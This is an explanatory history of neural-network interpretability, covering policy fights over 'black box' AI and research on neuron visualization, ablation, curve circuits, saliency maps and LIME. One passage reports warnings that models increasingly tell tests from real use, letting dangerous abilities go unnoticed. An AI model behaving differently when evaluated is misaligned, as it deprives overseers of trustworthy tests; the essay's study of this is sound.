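The AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, recommended in its 2017 report that core public agencies, such as those responsible for criminal justice, health care, welfare and education, "should no longer use" black box systems. Two of the report's four authors, Alex Campolo and Kate Crawford, later wrote "Enchanted Determinism". The report used "black box" broadly, to include software that agencies had licensed from a vendor or built themselves without outside review. It said such systems should, at a minimum, be open to public auditing, testing and review. An agency could meet that minimum with a network whose inner steps nobody understood, so the recommendation was mostly about access and accountability and depended very little on what interpretability research might achieve.

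In April 2018, the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence wrote that it was not acceptable to deploy a system that could have a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take". The committee added that thorough explanations were "not yet possible" for deep neural networks, so some uses of them might have to wait until someone found an alternative.

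The Lords committee's "yet" implied that the opacity was temporary, which was a reasonable belief when the US defence research agency DARPA was already funding a large programme on explainable AI. Geoffrey Hinton, however, thought that requiring explanations would be a disaster, since people can't explain most of their own decisions either. Lipton had pointed out two years earlier that an explanation can satisfy everybody and still be wrong, and the committee's test included no way to detect this. A bank that took "satisfactory" to mean "satisfactory to the customer" could have passed by giving a convincing but inaccurate explanation.

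### The announcement that the problem was solved

In late October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included plans for testing powerful models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, sent him a letter of protest. According to the Press Herald, many investors and founders of smaller companies thought that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were welcoming regulation because it would keep competitors out. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, told reporters that reporting requirements would make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. He also feared for open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify.

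In the letter, the firm said that advocates of safety guidelines often bring up the black box nature of AI models, whose logic is not transparent. It then said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. The firm used the same sentence in written evidence to another House of Lords committee, for an inquiry into how to promote innovation in large language models while managing the risks (techUK, *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*). Casado made the claim a third time in a statement for a US Senate forum on 6 December, writing that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*).

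Casado defined the black box problem as being unable to explain the reasoning behind a model's conclusions. That is at least the decision claim, and publishing the weights does nothing about it. Publishing them would solve the problem only if he had meant that outsiders can't get at a model. He named no paper, method or company responsible for the advances. He may have had in mind Anthropic's report that autumn that it could pick out readable features in a very small language model. But that model had a single layer, so the result could not have shown that the problem was solved for the models people were using. Earlier in the same statement, Casado complained that people who warn of catastrophe offer "minimal or no data" for their claims.

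Casado's announcement that the black box problem was over also supported his argument that open-source software is safe because thousands of people read every line and find the flaws. That argument is reasonable for ordinary programs. But an AI model consists mostly of weights, and a volunteer who reads through billions of them will not find a flaw the way a programmer finds a bug. Announcing that the problem was over let Casado apply the argument to models without addressing this obvious objection.

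The Press Herald listed Amjad Masad of the software company Replit, Arthur Mensch of the French AI developer Mistral, and Tobi Lütke of Shopify among the letter's signatories. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* also lists the economist Tyler Cowen, the programmer John Carmack, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun's signature is surprising. In 2017 he had told a conference that interpretability was unnecessary because testing was what counted, and that view does not depend on anyone having solved interpretability.

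Researchers scorned the claim. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and works on the problem the firm had declared solved, called it "massively against the scientific consensus". He said that almost anyone in machine learning should have known it was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2024* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that no AI researcher would support it, "despite some recent promising first steps". LeCun's signature is weak evidence against Alexander's statement, because people who sign a letter may not agree with every line of it. Carmack, another signatory, said afterwards that he had not proofread the letter, that the claim was "clearly incorrect" and that he did not much care about the matter.

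Casado, too, eventually conceded that the claim wasn't true. Garrison Lovely and a co-author reported in *Lies and deception* (2024) that months later he still had it pinned on his Twitter page, and that neither he nor the firm had answered a request for comment. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, neither the firm nor any signatory is known to have written to either government to correct the record.

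Both of those accounts come from opponents. Lovely's article attacks the firm's campaign against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, and the website accompanies a book that argues against building superhuman AI. The wording of the claim is easy to check, though, and Casado's own statement is still on a Senate website. The critics are less careful when they estimate the field's progress. If Anyone Builds It compares interpretability with the understanding that engineers had of their chess program Deep Blue, in which they could explain every number, and puts the field's achievements at under a thousandth of that. It says this is "not a calculated figure" but "we stand by it anyway". No one had measured the field's progress, but a thousandth is surely closer to the truth about 2023 than "resolved" was.

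Andreessen Horowitz has since made a more modest argument for open models in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a joint letter of July 2026 also signed by IBM, Dell and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, the signatories write that open models let a broad community of researchers and developers "examine their behavior", find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. People can examine how a model behaves without being able to explain it, so this claim doesn't depend on solving the black box problem.

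### Tests in place of explanations

British politicians seem to have considered the problem unsolved. In May 2024 the House of Commons committee responsible for science and technology called the black box perhaps the most far-reaching challenge that AI poses. According to a summary on Wired-Gov, the reasons for an output "may be unknowable", though the system's predictions may still be better than a person's. The committee concluded that if people cannot view the chain of reasoning, they need "stronger testing of the outputs".

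Six years earlier, the Lords had said that systems affecting people's lives should not be used until their decisions could be explained. The Commons committee was willing to allow them without an explanation if their results were tested more rigorously. LeCun had argued nearly the same thing against Caruana in 2017. The MPs were more pessimistic than the Lords, since they accepted that the systems' reasoning might be unknowable rather than just unknown so far.

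The EU's legislators had done something similar in the AI Act. They kept the right to an explanation for decisions about individual people. They treated the most powerful general models as a possible risk to society as a whole, and required developers to evaluate these models and deliberately attack them to find weaknesses, both of which a company can do without understanding the model.

After a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a group of governments commissioned a review of the science of AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. In the interim report of May 2024, Bengio and his colleagues wrote that developers understood little about how their general-purpose models operate, and that research into explaining them was at an early stage. In the first full report, in January 2025, they mentioned recent progress but described the research as still "nascent" and the inner workings of models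 as "largely inscrutable", even to their developers. In February 2026 they still warned that even developers often find it difficult to predict how a model will behave. Headlines in between, including those about Anthropic's breakthrough of March 2025, might have suggested a bigger change. Reports that need the agreement of so many experts tend to be cautious, but these were written to inform governments rather than to sell a product.

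The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, says, "Today, the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood." It adds that technologists know roughly how language models work but often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. The administration was generally trying to remove rules on AI, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. It was concerned that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. The plan proposed a research programme, led by DARPA, on interpretability, controlling AI systems and making them robust against attack. It did not propose requiring companies to explain anything about a model before releasing it.

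Other American measures on frontier models have also relied mainly on tests. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with independent experts. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. An evaluator might well use interpretability tools, but neither measure depends on anyone being able to explain a model's output.

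That may be a weakness, because a test is only informative if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Bengio and his colleagues warned in their 2026 report that models were increasingly distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Caruana's pneumonia model had passed its tests because the old records came from hospitals that already treated asthma patients well. A model that detects tests is a harder case, because an auditor can't fix the problem by collecting better records.

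## Looking at single neurons in image networks, 2012 to 2020

From 2013, several groups studied single neurons in networks that classify photographs. If Pierre Baldi's comparison with a remembered phone number is right, they should have found nothing in particular. Some found neurons that responded to dog faces or beds, while others found that single neurons were nothing special. It took several years to work out how both could be right.

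Displaying the weights as pictures had worked for AlexNet's first layer. In higher layers, the weights multiply the activations of other neurons, so a picture of them means little until researchers know what those neurons respond to. Researchers therefore studied the inputs that excite a neuron.

AlexNet and its successors also apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. Each position has its own neuron, but these copies differ only in which part of the picture they respond to, so researchers usually count them as one. Counted this way, AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 neurons.

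### Two ways to find out what excites a neuron

The simpler way is to run thousands of photographs through the network, record how strongly the neuron responds to each, and look at the top nine or so. If all nine show dogs, the neuron may respond to dogs, but it could also be responding to fur, eyes, collars or lawns, which photographs of dogs often share.

The alternative is to generate a picture from scratch. The researcher starts with random noise and uses backpropagation to calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the neuron's activation. A program then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and the process repeats many times. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and their colleagues introduced the method in 2009, and the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via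 Feature Visualization* (2019) describes their version as a search for the picture x with the highest activation a(x).

By itself this works badly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, compare the usual result to an optical illusion for networks, a picture full of noise and fine repeating patterns that excites the neuron strongly and looks like nothing. So researchers subtract a penalty for unnatural pictures:

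x* = arg max [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here R(x) measures how unnatural the picture is, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. One common choice of R adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which are large in noise and small in a smooth image. Suppose λ is 0.1. A noisy picture with an activation of 30 and an R of 250 scores 30 − 25 = 5. A smoother one with an activation of 20 and an R of 60 scores 20 − 6 = 14, so the program selects it.

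Other ways to discourage noise include blurring the picture at every step, or shifting and rotating it slightly so that only patterns that survive the movement are rewarded. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several such methods, along with free software for trying them. With all of these methods, the noise comes back if the penalty is weak, while a strong penalty produces lifelike pictures but makes it hard to tell how much of the picture reflects the neuron and how much reflects the researcher's idea of what pictures should look like.

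Generated pictures help separate what excites a neuron from what merely accompanies it. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron whose generated picture seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When they generated several pictures designed to differ from one another, some showed the texture of fur but no eyes. They then checked the photographs that excited the neuron and found, among the dogs, a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

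Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* called a display built from such pictures "almost a kind of MRI for neural networks". That comparison is generous, because a generated picture shows what would excite a neuron most, and most neurons respond far less strongly to an ordinary photograph.

### A fault that someone found by looking

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University wrote that as long as nobody understood why networks like AlexNet worked, improving them was a matter of trial and error. They added a step to the search through photographs. After finding a photograph that excited a neuron, they set all the other activations in that layer to zero and ran the network's operations roughly in reverse, back to pixels. This produced a faint picture of the part of the photograph that had caused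 the response.

They did this for a random selection of neurons in each layer, using the nine strongest responses for each. In the second layer they found corners and combinations of edges and colours, and in the third, textures such as mesh, as well as printed text. Some fourth-layer neurons responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and some fifth-layer neurons to keyboards or whole dogs in various poses. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer neuron seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. A similar picture might have helped Pomerleau see that his van had learned to steer by the verge.

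Zeiler and Fergus found a design fault in AlexNet. The first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but hardly anything in between. The second layer contained false patterns, like those that appear when a television camera films a finely striped shirt, because the first layer's filters moved across the picture four pixels at a time and sampled it too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them two pixels at a time, which removed the false patterns. With five guesses per photograph, their own copy of AlexNet missed 18.1 percent of the time, and the redesigned network missed 16.5 percent. The new network also had fuller connections in its middle layers, so the filter changes may not account for all of the improvement.

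This is still some of the best early evidence that looking inside a network is useful, because a test of accuracy confirmed what the pictures suggested. The pictures themselves were more doubtful. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reported that the method gave no recognisable images for the higher layers of a network without max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. In AlexNet, Zeiler and Fergus had recorded the positions of those largest activations as a photograph passed up through the layers, then reused them on the way back down to make the picture, so part of each picture's sharpness came from the original photograph. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) objected more broadly that interpreting such pictures is subjective and is typically done by the people who invented the method.

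Zeiler and Fergus had one check that did not rely on visual judgment. They slid a grey square across a photograph and measured the neuron's response at each position. The neuron's activity fell sharply when the square covered the part highlighted in the reconstruction.

### Are neurons better than random mixtures?

A month later Fergus also co-wrote a paper that cast doubt on the whole approach, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In it, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) pointed out that inspecting single neurons assumes they are the right thing to inspect, and tested this assumption by comparing single neurons with random mixtures of neurons.

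A layer's activations form a list of numbers, say 0.5, 2 and 1 for a layer of three neurons. Studying the second neuron means reading off the 2. But a researcher could equally choose three random weights, such as 0.6, −0.3 and 0.7, and read off the weighted sum, 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.7 = 0.4. Such a set of weights is called a direction, and a single neuron is just the special direction with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on everything else. Szegedy and colleagues searched a set of images I for

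x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩, with x in I,

where φ(x) is the list of activations for image x, v is the direction, and the angle brackets stand for the weighted sum.

In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most activated one neuron were 0s, 5s and 6s with a round stroke at the bottom. The images that scored highest on one random direction were 2s with a loop at the lower left. Random directions seemed to have themes just as neurons did, both in this network and in AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lay in "the space, rather than the individual units".

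If that was right, a neuron that responds to dog faces is not evidence that the network is organised into meaningful neurons, because a meaningless mixture of neurons would have looked just as meaningful. But the experiment was small. The paper shows a few rows of images, chosen and described by the experimenters, and doesn't report how often either kind of row had a clear theme. Some of the themes may have come from the viewers, since people easily find something in common among nine pictures.

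David Bau and Bolei Zhou's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) replaced the human eye with a score. For Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, a neuron is readable if it marks out the same parts of pictures as some concept that people have a word for. They assembled a collection of images in which people had labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, nearly 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron they found the places in all these images where its activation was in its top half percent. They then compared this region M with the region L that people had labelled as, for example, "lamp":

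IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

IoU, short for "intersection over union", is the area that M and L share divided by the area that either covers, with each area summed over the whole collection before dividing. If a neuron marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 150, and 50 pixels are in both, the score is 50/200, or 0.25.

Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This is a low threshold, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8 percent of their area. They reported that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked. A neuron with a low score can still be a useful detector. The same group later found a neuron that scored only 0.09 for aeroplanes, yet its activation alone separated aeroplane photographs from others with 85.6 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

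Bau and colleagues then repeated Szegedy's comparison with this score. In a layer of two neurons, each photograph can be plotted as a point on a graph, with one neuron's activation on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. If the axes are rotated by 30 degrees, the points stay where they are and no information is lost, but each axis now measures a mixture of the two neurons. Bau and colleagues rotated all 256 axes of the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. If the rotation is reversed before the next layer, the network gives exactly the same answers as before.

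After the rotation, 80 percent fewer concepts had a matching detector, and partial rotations caused smaller losses. A longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks it tested. So the concepts tended to line up with individual neurons. The rotated network performed equally well, so the task didn't require this alignment, but training produced it anyway.

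The two findings are largely compatible because they answer different questions. Szegedy's group showed that random directions can look meaningful. Bau's group measured how often directions match a named concept, and found that neurons did so about five times as often as random directions. Olah and colleagues also found that random directions often seemed readable, but less often than neurons did. Bau's score only covers concepts that somebody has labelled, however, so a neuron that responds to something real but unlabelled counts as unreadable.

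### Switching neurons off

A neuron could match a concept perfectly and still make no difference to what the network does. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, tested this by ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what changes. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, first gave every neuron a score for how strongly it favoured one class of picture:

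selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average for all the other classes. A neuron that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8. The researchers then set each neuron's activation to zero and measured how much worse the network performed.

Morcos and colleagues found that removing a network's most selective neurons did not do the most damage to its performance. In a network that read handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In one that sorted small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so selective neurons tended to matter less, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. A 50-layer network trained on ImageNet showed no sign that selective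 neurons mattered more. The researchers also found that networks which had memorised their training examples depended more on a few directions in activation space than networks that did well on new pictures. They warned that studying highly selective neurons, or generating pictures that strongly activate them, "may be misleading".

The MIT group replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018). They confirmed that removing one neuron hardly affects overall accuracy, then examined each class separately. In an AlexNet trained to tell apart 365 kinds of place, switching off a neuron that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 15 points on bedrooms and 23 on youth hostels. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by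 50 points. Losses like these are hard to see in an average over 365 classes, since a 23-point drop in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

For any neuron, the worst-hit of 365 classes will look bad partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues ran the same test on random directions and found that the damage was more concentrated for neurons. They also found that a neuron's selectivity, which had failed to predict the overall loss, predicted the largest loss in any single class fairly well.

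So selective neurons are not especially important to the network as a whole, as Morcos's group argued, although some classes depend on them heavily, as Zhou's group found. Morcos's group normally trained their image networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations to speed up training, while Zhou's main examples came from a plain AlexNet without it. Morcos's group found that batch normalisation made single neurons less selective, Bau's group found that it left fewer neurons matching a concept, and Zhou's group found that it reduced the information neurons carried about particular classes. Whether a neuron has a recognisable meaning therefore depends partly on how the network was trained.

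Morcos and colleagues had also acknowledged that their test was limited because it measured preferences for classes and not for features. A neuron that responds to curves would have a class selectivity near zero, because clocks, cups and snakes all have curves, but it could still be interpretable and useful.

The most convincing ablation is in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). Bau, Zhu and colleagues trained VGG-16, a deeper successor to AlexNet, on scenes and examined the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer. They found the neurons whose removal most damaged the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other places, and only then checked what those neurons responded to. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four cut accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4 to 64.0 percent, and removing the top 20 cut it to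 53.5, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy over all scenes barely changed. When they removed the other 492 neurons instead, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7 percent.

The researchers chose the neurons by their effect and named them afterwards, so they could not have picked neurons for their attractive names. They also switched off 20 neurons associated with trees in a network that generates pictures of churches. This removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden.

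### Curves, cats and cars

While the MIT group scored neurons by the thousand, a team at OpenAI led by Chris Olah studied a few of them in great detail. They worked on InceptionV1, an image network that Google researchers had built in 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed treating a network as biologists treat a cell under a microscope, and made three claims:

- Features are the basic units of a network. Each corresponds to a direction, which is often a single neuron, and researchers can understand it.
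- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

They called these claims speculative and compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. They acknowledged that their evidence for features recurring across networks was only anecdotal. It was mainly that they had found curve detectors and a few other simple features in AlexNet, VGG and other networks they had examined.

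Their main example was a family of ten neurons in an early layer that respond to curves, each at a different angle. The evidence that these neurons detect curves was much more thorough than nine photographs and a caption. Pictures generated to excite them always showed curves, even when the program had to make the pictures differ from one another. When researchers slowly rotated a photograph of a curve, one neuron's response faded as the response of the neuron for the next angle grew. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) also drew artificial curves of every angle and radius. Some of these raised a neuron's response to 24 standard deviations above its average on real photographs. Changes in colour and brightness had little effect on the responses.

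They also checked what else might excite a curve neuron. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, according to whether they contained a curve at the right angle. The strongest responses were reliably to curves, but weak responses are far more common than strong ones. After weighting every response by its size and frequency, the team found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the neuron's total activation.

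The other 45 percent came from images in which Cammarata had seen no suitable curve. The team attributed this to noise and labelling errors, and showed that many of those images contained faint curves he had missed. They may well be right, but this is an awkward way to test a theory, because when the neuron's response conflicted with Cammarata's label, they tended to assume the label was wrong. They also found that tiny changes in a curve's angle could alter the response dramatically, and called the neurons "fragile and non-robust".

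The strongest evidence came from the weights. A curve neuron gets much of its input from simpler curve neurons in the layer below, each connected through a small grid of weights. When two neurons respond most to curves at the same angle, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so short curves in the right places add up to a longer one. When they respond most to opposite angles, the weights are negative. The team then set all the weights of a small network by hand, following this design. *Curve Circuits* (2021) shows that the handmade neurons respond approximately as the learned ones do across a range of angles and radii. The team had therefore recovered the procedure in this small part of one network well enough to rebuild it.

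Some neurons were harder to interpret. In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had shown generated pictures for neuron 55 in one of InceptionV1's later layers, which contained cats and foxes, but also cars. "Zoom In" described the neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that it responds to something cats and cars share, such as a pair of round shiny things side by side, because the generated pictures had whiskers and furry legs in some places and shiny car bodywork in others.

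They called this a polysemantic neuron, meaning one that responds to several unrelated things, and thought such neurons a major obstacle to their programme. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them has to serve 25 possible connections, and nobody can say what it is for. They suspected that networks mix features in this way to fit more of them into a limited number of neurons, an idea they named superposition. (Cammarata has since decided that this reading was a mistake, as he explains in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.)

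### How much of the network this explained

By 2020, research had shown that some neurons in the middle and upper layers of image networks are meaningful, so the claim that single neurons have no meaning was false as a general statement. For a few of these neurons, the evidence was as good as neuroscientists usually have for a cell in the brain. It was much harder to say how many meaningful neurons there were.

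The best count comes from Bau and colleagues' 2017 study, in which human judges looked at the 15 image patches that most activated each neuron in a scene-trained AlexNet and decided whether a short description fitted most of them. The judges accepted a description for 882 of the 1,376 neurons in five layers, or 64 percent. But these descriptions cover only each neuron's strongest responses. Someone who had looked only at a curve neuron's top 15 patches would have written "curves" and missed the other 45 percent.

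The share is far smaller if only thoroughly explained neurons count. The OpenAI team explained ten curve neurons that well, less than 0.2 percent of InceptionV1's roughly 5,800 neurons. They had expected the work to take a week, but it took months. They had also sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers, about 18 percent of the total, into families such as edges, curves and fur, but they gave many of those neurons only a few minutes' attention and had little confidence in some of the families. Cammarata later recalled that they could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. "Zoom In" says that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model".

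The team argued that the months spent on curve neurons were not a fair guide to how long the rest would take, since they had understood the basics of those neurons at first glance. That may be true, but a first glance had also suggested that a neuron responding to fur detected the top of a dog's head. Labeling a neuron "unreadable" can also be a mistake. Gorton (2024) used newer tools to study the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that some neurons nobody had been able to interpret were helping to represent readable features.

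Even a correct description of every neuron would not show which ones determined a particular answer. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) listed understanding the neurons as only one of "two not at all easy steps", the other being to understand the weights that connect them. Zeiler and Fergus had encountered the problem in 2013 with a photograph of a car. The fifth-layer neuron with the strongest response was responding to the lettering on the bodywork, so anyone inspecting neurons would have guessed that the network recognised the car by its lettering. But when they slid the grey square across the picture, they found that the answer depended most on the wheel.

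## Controlled tests of methods that explain single decisions

Zeiler and Fergus had used a grey square to find out what an answer depended on without interpreting any neurons. From 2013 many researchers pursued this narrower aim. They addressed the decision claim rather than the network's general procedure, and tried to mark the pixels or words that had mattered most to one output. Their pictures were usually convincing. From 2018 other researchers used controlled tests to check whether the pictures were also correct, and several popular methods did badly.

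### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of an input said to have mattered most to an output. At Oxford, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network has no such weights, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. But for tiny changes to one particular photograph I₀, a linear model is a good approximation:

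S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

S(I) is the network's score for a class, such as "leopard", and w lists how fast that score changes as each pixel value changes. Backpropagation computes all of w in one pass. A colour pixel has red, green and blue values, so it has three entries in w, and the map shows the largest absolute value among them. If raising a pixel's red value by 0.01 raises the leopard score by 0.03, the red entry is 3. If the green and blue entries are −5 and 1, the map shows 5 at that pixel.

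The Oxford group used these maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest. Their network had been trained only on labels, yet with five guesses it missed 46.4 percent of the time, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, which had also been trained on locations. The maps therefore contained some information about where the object was, but locating an object isn't quite the same as explaining the network's decision. A map that always outlined the object would do well in this contest, but it would be wrong about any network that had learned to rely on the background, as the one in Pomerleau's van relied on the grass.

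Gradients also have a known weakness in that they can be zero for a pixel the score depends on. Suppose a network's only input is one pixel with value x, and its score is 2x until the score reaches 1, where it stays. At x = 1, a small change to the pixel doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero. A method called integrated gradients starts from a blank picture, averages the gradient as the real picture fades in, and multiplies the average by the pixel's value. In this example, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the second, so the average is 1 and the pixel is credited with the whole score. Guided Backpropagation, another variant, builds on Zeiler and Fergus's way of running a network in reverse. It sets negative gradients to zero at each step on the way down to the pixels.

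### LIME and a worked example

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method that works on any model, because it needs only the model's outputs. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes altered copies of an input by deleting words at random or greying out patches of a photograph. It records the model's output f(z) for each copy z, then looks for the simple linear model g that makes this sum smallest:

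Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

The number π(z) gets smaller as the copy gets less like the original input, so g has to be accurate mainly near that input. A limit on how many words g can use keeps it readable.

Suppose a model scores film reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the whole review is "not bad". Only four copies are possible.

| Copy | Closeness π | Model's score f | Fitted score g |
|---|---|---|---|
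| not bad | 1 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| not | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| bad | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| (no words) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The best fit is g = 0.10 + 0.46 × "not" + 0.16 × "bad", where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. LIME would therefore show both words as evidence for a positive review. This is correct for "bad" in this review, since deleting it lowers the model's score from 0.8 to 0.4, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the word generally raises the score. The weights also depend on how the researcher defines closeness. If the empty copy's π drops from 0.2 to 0.05, the weight on "bad" rises from 0.16 to about 0.30. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting LIME explanations.

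Ribeiro and colleagues had good evidence that LIME can expose a faulty model. They deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and asked whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Ten students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Seeing the photographs again may also have helped, but the explanations certainly identified the fault correctly, because the researchers had introduced it themselves.

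They also found a fault that nobody had planted. A program that classified newsgroup posts as Christian or atheist was 94 percent accurate on posts it hadn't trained on. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the posts' headers. Its accuracy on web pages about religion was only 57.3 percent. As with Caruana's pneumonia records, more data from the same source would not have revealed the problem. However, the newsgroup program wasn't a neural network, and the husky classifier was a simple model built on top of one.

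### Maps of networks that know nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. If they do, they should change when the learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained ImageNet network with random numbers, one block of layers at a time from the top down, and computed saliency maps for the same photographs at each stage.

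Plain gradient maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights, as they should. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients maps still showed the bird in the photograph after the researchers had randomised several blocks, so a person judging by eye would have missed the change in the pixels' scores. The correlation between the signed scores and those in the original map fell to about zero almost at once. The bird stayed visible because integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, which preserves the photograph's outline whatever the network has learned.

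Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they matched more than 95 percent of the training pictures to those labels. Such a network has only memorised its examples and does no better than guessing on new ones. When one was trained this way on handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a 0 as evidence. They pointed out that if a method gives the same map for a CT scan after the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it explains nothing about how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis. Guided Backpropagation's maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. People also tend to notice edges, which probably explains why the maps had seemed sensible.

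That result may understate what Guided Backpropagation can do. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the pictures used. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a good map and a useless one will both mark the object. So the experimenters made pictures with two objects and trained one network to name a shape and another to name a digit. On these tasks, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation marked the object that determined the label, and their maps for a random network looked different from those for the trained networks. Guided Backpropagation can evidently reflect what a network has learned, but a user with only a photograph and its map cannot tell whether it has.

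### Removing the "important" pixels

A map that changes with the weights may still mark the wrong pixels. The obvious check is to blank out the marked pixels and measure how far accuracy falls, but accuracy may also fall because the network has never trained on pictures with blanked-out pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using a network that was 76.68 percent accurate on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each picture with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent.

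For each method, they therefore removed the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels it ranked most important from both the training and the test pictures, trained five new networks from scratch, and measured their accuracy. The better the method, the further accuracy should fall. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random removal on three collections of photographs and at every level of removal. They also did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random removal. Both add random noise to the picture many times and compute a map each time. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the maps, and VarGrad takes their variance. The more popular SmoothGrad, which takes a plain average of the maps, did no better than random removal.

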